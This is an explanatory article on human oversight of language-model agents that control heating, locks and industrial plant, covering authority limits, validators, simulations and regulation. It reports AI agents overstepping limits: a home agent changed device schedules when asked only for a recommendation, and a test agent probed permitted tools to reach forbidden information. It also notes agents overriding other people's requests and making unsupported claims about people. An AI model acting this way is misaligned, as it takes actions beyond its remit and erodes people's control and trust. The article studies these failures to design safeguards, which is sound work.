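# Human Oversight of Language-Model Agents That Control Homes, Buildings and Industrial Plant

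## The agent, the equipment and the people around it

Automatic controllers have run heating systems and factories for more than a century. A thermostat switches a boiler on and off, a feedback loop adjusts a valve, and a timer starts the fans before the staff arrive. People choose the temperatures and hours, and step in when something breaks. Since about 2023, researchers and vendors have been handing some of this human work to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An *agent* here is a program in which a language model repeatedly reads the state of an environment, chooses an action and carries it out through software tools. The equipment it controls, from a boiler to a distillation column, is the *plant*. Human oversight means keeping such an agent in check by approving, watching or reversing its actions, or by taking over from it.

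An agent differs from a chatbot that gives heating advice because it carries out the action itself. *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management* (2026), which evaluates a model that selects and commits appliance schedules itself, draws the same distinction between a fluent recommendation and an executable control action. An agent's mistake can do harm without the householder acting on it, because the bad command goes straight to the water heater.

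### One cycle

Take an office building, invented for illustration, with a boiler, one air handler (the large fan unit that heats or cools air and pushes it through the ducts), 40 room thermostats and electronic door locks. A timer starts the agent every ten minutes, day and night. One engineer is on call, which at three in the morning means one engineer asleep near a phone. On a cold Monday at 6:40 a single cycle might go like this:

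1. The agent reads the 40 room temperatures, the boiler's water temperature, the state of the air handler and the weather forecast.
2. It interprets them. The north-side rooms stand at 17 °C and are warming too slowly to reach 20 °C by eight.
3. It proposes an action: raise the target for the boiler water from 60 °C to 68 °C.
4. A *validator*, an automatic check that accepts or rejects a proposed action before it reaches the plant, compares the proposal with fixed limits.
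5. The agent sends the accepted value to the building's control system.
6. It reads back. One reading confirms that the control system now holds 68 °C as its target. Another, a cycle or two later, shows whether the water and the rooms have in fact warmed.

The second reading matters when the water stays at 60 °C, for example because the command arrived but the burner has failed. Without that reading, an agent would log the building as warm while the staff were cold.

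Published designs add steps to the middle of this cycle. The home agent in *Context-aware LLM-based AI Agents for Human-centered Energy Management Systems* (He and Jazizadeh, 2025) fetches the list of devices and their functions, then queries the current state of the device in question, and only then sends a command. This order stops it from trying to control a device the house does not have, such as a television. For process plants, *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among several agents that monitor, plan and write commands. A simulation tests each command, and a rule-based validator accepts or rejects it. If the validator rejects it, the model tries again. If the agents find no acceptable plan within a time limit, a conventional safety system takes over.

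### Where the agent sits

Control engineers divide control into layers. *Regulatory control* is the fast, conventional layer of thermostats and feedback loops that hold a *setpoint*, the target value for a temperature, pressure or level. The *supervisory layer* above it sets the setpoints and switches equipment between modes, a job usually done by operators or a schedule. The *protective system* is equipment independent of both layers that shuts the plant down or makes it safe when a reading crosses a limit, whatever the agent commands.

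| | Home | Invented office | Chemical plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory control | Thermostat that cycles the heating around 20 °C | Room thermostats; feedback loops on the boiler and air handler | Feedback loops on flows, pressures, temperatures and levels |
| Supervisory layer | The household and its weekly heating programme | Time schedule, engineer and now the agent | Control-room operators, helped by advanced control software |
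| Protective system | Boiler over-temperature cut-out, circuit breakers | Boiler cut-out, frost protection, a fire alarm that releases the exit doors | Independent shutdown functions, relief valves |

Operators handle the problems that fall between the bottom and top rows. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) ran 20 fault scenarios on a simulated acetone plant with eight feedback loops, 22 alarms and 11 independent shutdown functions. Without intervention, 18 of them ended with the plant stopped. The loops hold setpoints and the shutdown functions stop the plant, but neither will start a standby pump or cut throughput to protect a failing heat exchanger. Most agent designs are meant to take actions of this kind.

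Speed is the other reason for putting the agent there. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) uses a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard test plant whose reactor is unstable without control. The plant's feedback loops recompute the valve positions every 36 seconds. The language model above them runs when a new alarm sounds or at a check every two hours, but at most once every 15 minutes. Each of its decisions takes effect after a modelled delay of three minutes, during which the loops update five times. The model may move setpoints within fixed bounds, switch on ready-made control loops or start a pre-approved procedure, but it cannot write to a valve, and the plant trips at 3,000 kPa or 175 °C regardless of what the model does. If a model in this position stalls or loses its network connection, the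 loops continue to hold the last setpoints.

Buildings have similar timing limits. Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, reviewed 66 studies of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC). They cite about two seconds per decision for one design that controls chillers, the machines that make cold water for cooling. That is fast enough to decide which chillers to run, a choice that comes up every few minutes, but far too slow for the lower-level control loops, which must respond in less than a second.

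Some designs also use language models below the upper layer. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026), which itself leaves regulatory control unchanged, describes a ventilation case by Nogueira and Skogestad in which each control loop has its own language-model agent. A fixed priority rule resolves every conflict between constraints, whatever the models output, so the safety argument depends almost entirely on the rule.

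### What the language model adds

Besides schedules and feedback loops, the alternatives to a language-model agent include *model predictive control*, which computes the best series of moves from a mathematical model of the plant, and *reinforcement learning*, which trains a controller by trial and error, usually in simulation. Neubauer and colleagues conclude that these methods remain the better default for a well-defined numerical target. The most operationally grounded optimisation result they found was a 1.9% energy saving over an expert policy for a hospital's chillers, in a simulation of the plant.

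Language models are more useful when nobody has specified the target as a number. Kaushik, Tan and Yu (2026), in *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI*, imagine a user who asks an agent to "take care of my plants", which a feedback loop cannot take as input. An agent built by He and Jazizadeh was asked for living-room light good for reading. It found the lamp at brightness 50 and raised it to 75. Kaushik and colleagues also compared an agent that had no training on the task with a reinforcement-learning controller in a simulated 241-day wheat season. The agent's results were comparable in the setting where the controller had trained, and substantially better when the weather, location and soil were different.

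The evidence that language models help with unfamiliar faults is mixed. Alhazmi gave the same summary of the plant's state to several language models and to a plain table of nine alarm-response rules. The table and the main model, Claude Sonnet-5, both kept the plant running in all 39 test episodes, but by the end of the episode the model had identified the right cause in 26 cases and the table in only 3. That is a real gain, though the model was choosing from a fixed list of 12 causes, so it could not have identified a fault that nobody had foreseen. Conventional advanced control, tuned for this particular plant, also kept it running in all 39 episodes and made about 12% more product. The model also made changes in 9 of the 15 episodes where the right decision was to leave the plant alone. The case for using the model seems strongest in plants where nobody has tuned an advanced controller.

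A language model can give a written reason for setting the boiler water to 68 °C, which the engineer can dispute, whereas a controller trained by reinforcement learning typically outputs only the number. Neubauer and colleagues warn that such explanations can be coherent, persuasive and wrong. They cite a fault classifier that labelled faults nearly perfectly but explained their causes unreliably. Explanations are therefore most useful to someone who can check them against the equipment.

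### A household agent and its errors

The language model is one part of the agent in He and Jazizadeh's study. The agent has a perception module for meters and sensors, a "brain" (the model with its instructions, stored data and memory of the residents' preferences) and an action module that talks to users and operates devices. The model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The study used one month of real consumption data from each of four houses in Texas and New York, but it simulated the devices, so switching on a lamp meant changing an entry in a file. The researchers gave the agent 120 requests for each house, 480 in all, and scored each answer 1, 0.5 or 0.

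| Task | Mean accuracy | Mean reply time |
|---|---|---|
| General information and support | 98% | 13 s |
| Remembering preferences | 97% | 12 s |
| Device status and control | 86% | 19 s |
| Energy analysis | 77% | 27 s |
| Scheduling and automation | 74% | 14 s |
| Cost questions | 49% | 49 s |
| All requests | 79% | 23 s |

Some of these figures overstate how well the agent did, because partly right answers earned half marks. Of the 80 answers about cost, only 21 were fully right, 37 were partly right and 22 were wrong. The scheduling score is too low, because the agent lost marks when the simulated device interface sometimes returned incomplete schedules.

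Some of the wrong answers were false statements about the house. The agent counted solar generation as an expense instead of a credit, picked the wrong meter record for the air conditioning, and reported kilowatts as kilowatt-hours. Looking up the devices first helps keep the agent from inventing a television, but it doesn't stop the agent from misreading a real meter.

The agent's output also varied. Across 20 requests to forecast energy use, it chose four different forecasting methods, because its instructions did not specify one. Neubauer and colleagues report the same problem in another system, whose recommendations changed from run to run. This makes such agents harder to test, because one good answer is weak evidence that the next will be good.

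A 23-second delay is negligible in the invented office's ten-minute cycle, though two of the cost answers took more than 600 seconds, longer than the whole cycle. Newer models would presumably get more of the sums right, but a designer would still have to decide what the building does when a reply is late.

One exchange is more relevant to oversight than any of the scores. The agent was asked only to recommend an energy-saving schedule for the home. It analysed the consumption data, recommended a schedule, and then changed the devices' running schedule to match. He and Jazizadeh reasonably remark that some users may like the convenience and others may want more control, but the design gave users no chance to choose beforehand.

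### If the person does nothing

The usual terms for a person's position are *in*, *on* and *out of* the loop. People use them loosely, and the clearest way to define them is by what happens if the person does nothing.

With a person in the loop, the agent waits for approval before acting, so if the person does nothing, the setpoint doesn't change. With a person on the loop, the agent acts without waiting for approval, while the person watches and can stop or reverse the action. If the person does nothing, the action goes ahead and stays in effect. With a person out of the loop, the agent acts and nobody can stop it in time.

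Suppose the engineer in the invented office is in the loop but is in the shower at 6:40 and can't respond. The north-side rooms stay cold, which is a nuisance, and on a night of hard frost could mean burst pipes. Now suppose the engineer is on the loop, and at three in the morning a faulty sensor leads the agent to turn the boiler down. The engineer's phone buzzes, but the engineer stays asleep. Although assigned to supervise, the engineer is in practice out of the loop until the alarm clock rings. A person's position depends on whether they can respond at that hour, which a design document alone cannot settle.

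Neubauer and colleagues instead sort designs into four levels of responsibility. At the first level, the model advises and a person decides. At the second, a person reviews the model's output before anyone uses it. Both levels keep a person in the loop. At the third, the model issues low-stakes commands, such as comfort setpoints, that take effect immediately. A person could be on the loop or out of it at this level, since the definition doesn't specify whether anyone is watching. At the fourth, the model issues commands with direct safety implications and without human oversight, so people are out of the loop by definition.

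### How far deployment had gone by late 2026

Published research had put few of these agents into real buildings. Neubauer and colleagues examined 66 peer-reviewed papers published up to March 2026. They found four pilot studies and no sustained operation, and rated nothing ready for adoption. In the strongest field result, a model issued HVAC setpoints in a real office for about seven and a half weeks, with feedback from occupants, and the study reported energy savings of 47.9%. Vendors, whose material the review excludes, said they had gone further. The building-software company Willow has control agents that act on equipment within limits set by each customer, from asking for approval to acting alone, according to Climate Control News' *Willow live in 47 countries* (2026). The article does not include a count of customers who let the agents act alone. Honeywell had built an autonomous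 mode into its new building platform but had not switched it on, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in October in *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell*. The evidence for process plants still came mostly from simulations, and occasionally from laboratory rigs.

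## Deciding what the agent may change

He and Jazizadeh's home agent could change a household's schedule without being asked because its tools included a command to do this, and no rule limited when it could use that command. An agent's *authority* is the set of actions it may take and the conditions under which it may take them. A designer has to define this authority one action at a time, before connecting the agent to anything.

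### Listing and sorting the actions

The list should start from what the agent's login permits, which is usually far more than its job needs. In the invented office, the agent's job is to keep 40 rooms comfortable, but its login to the building's control system might also let it silence an alarm, edit the holiday timetable, mark a sensor as faulty or raise its own limits. These commands all belong on the list, even though none of them moves a valve or a fan. If the agent silences the wrong alarm at night, the engineer won't know to respond.

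For each entry, the designer then asks how easy it is to reverse, whom it affects, what the worst outcome is, and whether an independent device limits the damage.

Reversing a command is often easier than reversing its effect. If the agent raises a room from 20 °C to 22 °C, somebody can lower the target and the room recovers within about an hour. The agent can also relock a door that it unlocked at night, but a thief may already have taken the laptops. A gas valve closes in a second but takes much longer to reopen, because somebody has to check the burners downstream first. Opening and closing therefore need separate entries.

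The worst outcome of a command depends on when the agent sends it and how many commands it sends. Switching off the boiler is harmless in May, but over a frosty long weekend it can burst pipes. Setting one thermostat to 12 °C makes one room cold, while setting 40 that low means sending the staff home. A list of single commands doesn't show these differences, so it also needs entries for changing every device at once and for repeating the same command.

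The agent should have less freedom over actions that are harder for the people affected to see or correct. Office staff who are cold can complain, put on a jumper or leave, but a night cleaner may not even know that an agent controls the doors.

Independent devices often protect against a setting that is too high or one that is too low, but not both. The boiler's cut-out limits the water temperature, so a target that is too high mostly wastes gas. But frost protection starts the heating only when the pipes are close to freezing, long after the rooms have become too cold to work in. A device should count as independent protection only if it works without the agent's software, network and sensors.

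### Three levels of authority

*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for judging actions that language models propose for industrial plants, distinguishes three levels of authority. At the *advisory* level, the model may explain, rank problems, recommend a check or suggest calling somebody, but it cannot issue commands to the plant. At the *supervised* level, it may propose bounded corrective actions for a person to approve, provided the preconditions in the operating procedure hold. At the *constrained autonomous* level, it may propose actions from a predefined set within a predefined operating range, and the safety checks still apply.

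On the cold Monday morning in the office, an advisory agent would message the engineer that the north side will still be cold at eight. A supervised agent would send "raise boiler water to 68 °C" to the engineer's phone with an approval button. A constrained autonomous agent would send 68 °C to the validator and, if the value passed, to the control system.

Misra and colleagues define the levels for a whole deployment. In a building, each action needs its own level, because a level that suits the thermostats would give the agent far too much freedom over the locks.

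Their rule about changing levels is the most useful part. Authority may narrow during an episode because the evidence has degraded, conditions are abnormal or site policy requires it, but it may never widen because the model's output calls for a broader action. Even a technically useful recommendation fails if it exceeds the agent's role. In one of their test cases, set on a distillation column, the useful recommendation exceeds that role, so instead of acting directly the agent should use *escalation*, which means handing the decision to a person.

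A language model can argue fluently for more authority when it is relying on a misleading sensor reading or on text an attacker planted in its input. If a good argument could lift the limits on what the agent may change, those limits would fail in the cases they are meant to guard against.

The rule will sometimes block the model when it is right. For example, the north side may be at 7 °C and falling at three in the morning, with the boiler water already at its permitted maximum and the engineer asleep. The engineer can prepare for this by writing an extra permission that applies only while two separate room sensors read below 8 °C, a condition that ordinary code can test. That permission then depends on the engineer's earlier decision and the sensor readings, not on the model's output.

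Misra and colleagues define these levels but report no trial showing that plants run more safely with them. The gates in their evaluation concern the checking of individual actions, and they warn that passing the evaluation does not authorise anyone to deploy an autonomous controller.

### Keeping the limits outside the model

Writing limits into an agent's instructions helps, but it isn't enough. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested groups of agents, each acting for a different person, on completing a shared food order or booking. In each group, one person had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agents' instructions included house rules against overriding one another or checking out early. Groups of Claude models did better with these rules, but agents in them still overrode one another.

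The researchers also added a rule to the ordering software that refused checkout until the agent had read all its pending messages. They then reran group orders that had previously failed. Claude Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of them, against 46% when they were rerun without the rule. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 62% and 30%. The two tests are not directly comparable, but an agent cannot check out by ignoring the software rule, as it can with an instruction.

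For physical equipment, the simplest such limit is a closed list of commands. The office agent gets one function for setting a room temperature and another for setting the boiler water temperature, but no general function for writing any value to any address. A small gateway program between the agent and the control system enforces an allowed range for each function. If the agent sends 95 °C for the boiler, the gateway rejects it, whatever explanation the agent gives.

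Each setting the agent may change needs a rate limit as well as a range. The office agent could switch the boiler setting between 55 °C and 75 °C on each of its 144 daily cycles while staying within its range, which would waste gas and wear out the burner. With a cap of 10 °C an hour, the full change would take at least two hours, so somebody would probably notice it, at least during the day.

The agent also needs its own credentials. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four other federal departments and agencies, covers *operational technology*, the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. Its definition includes building automation and physical access control, so it applies to the office. The document recommends setting read and write permissions for individual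 data points inside controllers. The office agent's account might be able to read several hundred values but write only 42: the 40 thermostats, the boiler-water target and the fresh-air setting.

Old equipment makes it harder to limit what the agent may change. Most operational-technology networks run without authentication or encryption, according to CISA. A controller on such a network acts on any well-formed command that reaches it, so a restricted account on the server doesn't limit the agent if the agent's computer can also contact the controller directly. The network then has to enforce the limit by letting the agent's computer reach only the gateway.

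The agent should not be able to change protective systems at all. CISA recommends separating control systems from safety systems on the network, so that an intruder in one cannot disable the other. This separation also protects against an agent's mistakes. The agent may read whether the boiler cut-out has tripped, but it must not be able to reset the cut-out, because a reset is also a write command, and a dangerous one after a trip.

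People need a way to bypass these controls. CISA calls emergency access non-negotiable and suggests emergency accounts with short lifespans and strict auditing. People also need their manual changes to last. If an engineer turns the boiler down by hand, an agent on a ten-minute cycle can turn it back up at the next cycle. The gateway should therefore lock the agent out of any setting that a person has changed manually until a person releases that setting.

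### A few exposed devices or the full interface

Home Assistant, a popular open-source home automation program, illustrates the trade-off between a narrow interface and a broad one. Its interface for language models accepts a fixed set of requests, such as switching something on, and only for devices the householder has chosen to expose. The program also has a general programming interface for managing devices, their integrations and the household's automations.

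In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) chose the general interface because the restricted one excludes all administrative tasks, and they wanted agents that could respond to failures such as an automation that had stopped halfway. An agent that can only switch lamps can do little about such failures. In their live test, the agent switched real lights on and off and wrote working automations.

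The researchers limited the agent themselves. They gave it a temporary access token that simulated a privileged user's access and that the householder could revoke at any time. They wrote each of its tools by hand, gave it no access to the operating system or network configuration, and left critical devices out of the test home. They then tried to make it reach the forbidden parts. It failed, but it tried to get the same information through the tools it had. A designer should therefore check what the permitted tools can do in combination.

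Revoking the token also leaves the agent's existing automations in place. Home Assistant stores automations and runs them itself, so permission to write them lets the agent act later, unsupervised. An automation that the agent wrote on Tuesday still runs on Friday, even if the householder cut the agent off on Wednesday.

| | Exposed devices only | General programming interface |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | The worst mistake involves a device the householder chose to expose | The agent can diagnose faults and repair or write automations |
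| Costs | The agent can do little about faults | The designer must build and maintain every limit |

The restricted interface is the better starting point for most homes. A household that wants more can let the agent draft automations as text, for someone to read before installing them.

### Advice from the security agencies

In December 2025 the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology (OT) with seven partner bodies from the US, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. Its main statement on language models is that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". The reasons given are that AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can fabricate plausible but false information.

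The sentence is narrower than a ban on control, because "safety" in the guidance always means physical safety, which fails when equipment hurts people or damages property. Restarting a boiler after its cut-out has tripped is a safety decision, but raising an office from 20 °C to 21 °C is not. The agencies also state, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety."

They are more cautious about control in general than about advice. They recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also want every AI-enabled process to have a fallback to conventional automation or manual operation. They want logs to identify the AI separately from ordinary users and machines. In the office, this would let the engineer see at once whether the agent or a colleague had set the boiler to 68 °C.

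The advice on data flow is harder to apply to an agent that acts. CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer designs that push data out of the control network to the AI, without giving the AI a standing connection back in. Where data must cross to business networks, they recommend one-way transfer. This suits an advisory agent well. A data diode, a hardware device that passes data in only one direction, could send the agent readings continuously without giving attackers a path to the boiler.

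A constrained autonomous agent cannot work that way, because its commands have to enter the control network. One compromise is for the agent to leave each request in a mailbox outside the network. A program inside the network collects the requests every few minutes, discards any that are not on the closed list and passes on the rest. The agent then has no open connection to the equipment. The mailbox is still a way in, though a much narrower one, and it follows the purpose of the guidance more than its exact wording.

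### European law as of December 2026

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must match the risks, the level of autonomy and the context. The overseers must be able to:

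- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

In a heated building, the stop button has to stop the agent but leave the heating running on its timetable, because cutting power to the boiler in winter isn't safe.

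These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set new dates. The duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the laws in Annex I, which include the one on gas appliances. A system already on the market by its start date comes under the duties only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

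Many building agents may never come under these rules. It depends largely on whether they count as a "safety component", a term the European Parliament and Council redefined in the same law. An AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety qualifies, whatever its purpose. Otherwise, a system that serves solely for convenience, efficiency, automation or similar purposes unrelated to safety is excluded. An agent that only adjusts office temperatures within a safe range probably falls outside the definition, but this is much less certain if it also controls the gas valve. The definition leaves open how far an independent cut-out counts in the designer's favour.

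Machinery, such as an air handler, falls under a separate law. The Machinery Directive governs new machines until 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation replaces it with no overlap, according to TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The Regulation requires manufacturers of machinery with autonomous or self-evolving control to keep it within its defined task and movement space and to ensure that people can correct it at any time to keep it safe.

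Some products will also need certification by a *notified body*, an independent organisation that assesses products before sale. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* identifies two properties that trigger this requirement: machine learning that performs a safety function, and self-evolving behaviour. Intertek (2025) points out that the Regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour in technical terms. This makes it unclear whether the term covers language-model agents, because the model inside an agent may stay fixed for months while its stored memory of the occupants' preferences changes what it does every week.

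The Digital Omnibus also stopped Article 14 from applying directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Between January 2027 and that date, makers of AI-controlled machinery will have the Regulation's general requirements to follow, but not the detailed ones on human oversight.

### When the occupants want different temperatures

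A shared office may soon contain several agents. One occupant's personal agent might request 24 °C in the north room while another's requests 19 °C. If both can change the thermostat setting, the thermostat follows the latest command, and the radiators heat up and cool down as the agents override each other.

Paliskara and colleagues studied agents that acted for different people and competed over shared resources. These resources included a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, group orders and bookings, and a queue of software changes, but not thermostats. The study compared teams with one agent per person against a single coordinator serving everyone. With the computing budget and Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result, teams whose agents could message each other achieved 30%, and teams without messaging achieved 7%.

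In the group orders and bookings, an agent overrode somebody's request at least once in 65% to 77% of team runs, depending on the model. Poor timing seems to explain some of the failures. In at least 94% of completed runs, the request had gone to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had it in view when ordering in only 47% to 67% of completed runs.

Letting only one agent write to the thermostats is sensible but may not be enough on its own. When the researchers allowed only a lead agent to check out, it honoured the request about as often as in a plain rerun. Clear rules worked better. In the clinic, explicit booking procedures raised the success of teams using Opus 5 from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. Temperature is harder in one respect, because people can't divide it the way a group divides a food order, so somebody won't get quite the temperature they want.

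In the invented office, only the building's agent changes the thermostat settings, and it must read all pending requests first. The building manager decides whose instructions count, sets the permitted range and records any medical needs, which take priority within that range. Among the remaining requests, the agent uses the median. If three people ask for 19, 21 and 24 °C, the median is 21 °C. If the third person's agent exaggerates and asks for 30 °C, the median stays at 21 °C, whereas the average would rise from 21.3 °C to 23.3 °C.

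The building's agent should also count one request per person and ignore what a personal agent reports about anyone but its own user. A personal agent can easily claim that everyone in the room agrees on 24, and that claim is hard to check. Paliskara and colleagues found that in more than half of the group-order runs with Claude teams, agents made at least one claim about a person that their information did not support.

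### The authority table for the office

The table below sets strict limits on the agent's control of the gas valve and the door locks. If gas leaks, a detector wired to the valve can close it faster than the agent could, and needs no judgement. If the agent closed the valve by mistake on a freezing night, the building would have no heat until somebody came to reopen the valve. A mistake with the locks could let a thief in or keep somebody from getting out. The doors already lock on a timetable each evening, so the agent would add little.

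The numbers are illustrative. An engineer would have to set them for the actual boiler, ducts and occupants.

| Equipment | Level | The agent may change | A person decides | Authority narrows when | Independent protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room thermostats | Constrained autonomous | 19–23 °C in working hours, 16–23 °C otherwise; 1 °C per room per half-hour | Values outside the range; lowering more than ten rooms within an hour | A sensor stops updating or disagrees with its neighbours: that room returns to the timetable | Frost protection, for the pipes only |
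| Boiler-water temperature | Constrained autonomous | 55–75 °C, by at most 10 °C an hour; up to 80 °C while two room sensors read below 8 °C | Switching the boiler off; resetting the cut-out | The water does not follow the target: advisory only | Over-temperature cut-out |
| Ventilation | Constrained autonomous | Fresh air between the design minimum and maximum; one change per half-hour | Going below the minimum; stopping the air handler | The fire alarm or frost protection is active: read only | Fire alarm and frost protection, which override the agent |
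| Door locks | Advisory | Nothing; it may report a door left open | Locking, unlocking and access rights | It has no write access to lose | Fire alarm, which releases the exit doors |
| Gas valve | Advisory | Nothing; it may report unusual gas use | Closing and reopening | It has no write access to lose | Gas detector, which closes the valve |

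## Checking a proposed action before it reaches the equipment

The authority table limits what the office agent may change and by how much, but a permitted change can still be a bad idea at a particular moment. A validator can test for that before the command is sent. Vyas and Mercangöz ran five kinds of validator against the same faults in OperAItor, the simulated acetone plant with 20 fault scenarios. The validators range from a simple check of the command's form to rules combined with a simulation.

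### Is the command well formed?

The check that takes the least work is whether the equipment can carry out the command at all. Small language models sometimes issue commands that fail it. *Trail* (2026) describes a test home with two lights, a thermostat and a front-door lock, controlled by small versions of Qwen2.5. One version tried to switch on a bedroom air conditioner, which the home doesn't have. Another set a lamp's brightness to 150, which is not a valid level.

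In *SmartIntent* (2026), a design for building automation, ordinary code checks the command's format and required fields, whether the device exists and can do what the command asks, and whether each value is in range. A language model judges only whether the command matches the user's request. This division is sensible because code gives the same answer every time but can't easily interpret a request like "make it cosy".

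OperAItor checks every plan this way. A plan contains up to three commands, such as changing a setpoint, cutting the feed or starting a standby pump. The simplest of the five configurations has no further check and sends the first plan that passes.

A well-formed command can still do harm. For one request in the *Trail* home, every version of the model produced a command that could leave the front door unlocked, possibly overnight. The command would pass a check of its form because the lock exists and can be unlocked.

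### The leaking drum

One OperAItor scenario shows the same problem in a process plant. Vapour from the top of the distillation column condenses and collects in a drum. Some of this liquid, called *reflux*, flows back to cool the top of the column, and the rest leaves as product. A feedback loop keeps the drum's level steady by drawing off more or less product. If the drum runs nearly empty, the protective system stops the plant.

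The drum starts leaking at minute 10. If nobody intervenes, the plant stops at about minute 46. An agent using the small model GPT-5 nano, whose commands were checked only for form, responded by lowering the drum's target level. The command passed because it named a real controller and a value within its range. To reach the lower level, the control loop drew off more liquid while the leak was also draining the drum, and the plant stopped at about minute 23.

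When a simulation checked the plans, the agent instead cut the feed and raised the target temperature at the top of the column. A warmer top needs less reflux, so the drum kept enough liquid until the leak ended, as scheduled in the scenario.

More information did not reliably prevent this kind of mistake. In extra trials on six scenarios that had gone badly, Vyas and Mercangöz gave GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini additional descriptions of the control loops and the plant's behaviour. In several trials both models still proposed increasing the reflux while the drum was draining.

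### Asking a second model

In the second configuration, another call to the same language model acts as a judge of the plan. The judge receives the plan, the plant's current readings, the suspected fault and the limits on each command. It is instructed to check whether the plan addresses the fault, moves the controls in the right direction, keeps away from the protective limits and is proportionate. The judge returns a decision with a reason, a confidence level, the risks and a suggestion. A rejected plan goes back to the agent for revision.

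A language-model judge is easy to build because nobody has to write a simulation or a rule book. However, the judge works from the same description of the plant as the agent, and a model that makes a mistake about a draining drum when proposing a plan may well repeat it when reviewing one. *Engineering process plants as code in the age of agentic AI* (2026) argues that, in plant design, a reviewer built on the same model as the designer is not truly independent, and that its output is evidence for a human reviewer rather than verification.

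### Predicting the result with a digital twin

A *digital twin* is a simulation of the plant, started from its current state, that predicts what an action would do. OperAItor uses it as follows:

1. Copy the plant's present state into the simulation, including any active faults.
2. Apply the proposed plan and run the simulation forward 30 minutes, assuming that those faults persist.
3. Accept the plan if the disturbed readings return to acceptable values and stay there for at least two minutes, without crossing a protective limit or setting off a new high-priority alarm.
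4. If no plan achieves this, compare the best one with doing nothing. A plan that avoids a stop ranks above one that doesn't, and a later stop ranks above an earlier one.
5. Apply the best plan only if it improves on doing nothing, and look again ten minutes later.

The fourth step matters because full recovery is often not possible. When GPT-5 nano could make repeated decisions, the twin accepted the first proposal as a full recovery in only 3% of cases. Without the comparison, the validator would have rejected many plans that at least gained time.

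In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) explain when a simulation is worth running. If the agent only chooses between operating modes, code can check the choice against a map of permitted transitions with almost no computation. A setpoint change requires a prediction of the plant's behaviour, because the new value may be valid but unreachable, for example if the cooling valve is already fully open.

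### Rule-based gates

The fourth configuration applies ADMIT, the framework behind the benchmark by Misra and colleagues. The agent must submit a structured record with its plan, and code passes the record through a series of gates. For the office agent's proposal to raise the boiler water to 68 °C, the gates might work like this:

| Gate | What it checks | In the office |
|---|---|---|
| T0, record | The record is complete and its references exist | It names the boiler setting, the new value and the readings relied on |
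| T1, evidence | The cited evidence is in a trusted log and suits this type of action | The log shows the north-side rooms at 17 °C at 6:40 |
| T2, hazard | The record identifies the relevant danger | It names overheated water and the boiler cut-out |
| T3, permission | Authority, operating mode, procedure, confidence and reversibility are in order | The agent may change this setting, and it has checked the water sensor |

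At T1, the log must contain readings that support the proposed action. The agent's own diagnosis, such as a weak burner, does not count as evidence. More drastic actions need more support. In OperAItor, for example, opening the valve that releases gas from the reactor requires pressure readings and a recovery plan.

A record that fails any gate is rejected. Misra and colleagues deliberately avoid a total score, in which a persuasive explanation could make up for missing authority. They also treat checking a reading, holding the current settings and calling a person as valid actions, so the agent has something acceptable to propose when the evidence is poor.

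Vyas and Mercangöz tested the gates separately with a program that submitted prepared bad proposals. The gates blocked the program in 12 of 20 cases: four attempts to bypass a protective function, six requests for drastic action without the required evidence, and two changes with missing procedure steps. This protection is useful against particular violations but far from complete. None of the four gates predicts what will happen to the plant, so a plan to lower the level of a leaking drum could pass if its record were in order.

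### Adding a safety margin

The fifth configuration adds gate T4, which runs the same kind of 30-minute simulation. T4 checks whether the plan would bring the plant too close to a protective limit, but not whether the plant would recover.

For each reading $s$, with normal value $s_{\text{nom}}$ and protective limit $L$, the margin is

$$m = \frac{L - s}{L - s_{\text{nom}}} \text{ for an upper limit}, \qquad m = \frac{s - L}{s_{\text{nom}} - L} \text{ for a lower limit.}$$

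The margin is 1 at the normal value and 0 at the limit. The gate takes the smallest margin of any reading at any time in the 30 minutes and calls it $M$. It rejects the plan if a reading crosses its limit, or if

$$M_{\text{plan}} < M_{\text{nothing}} - 0.2.$$

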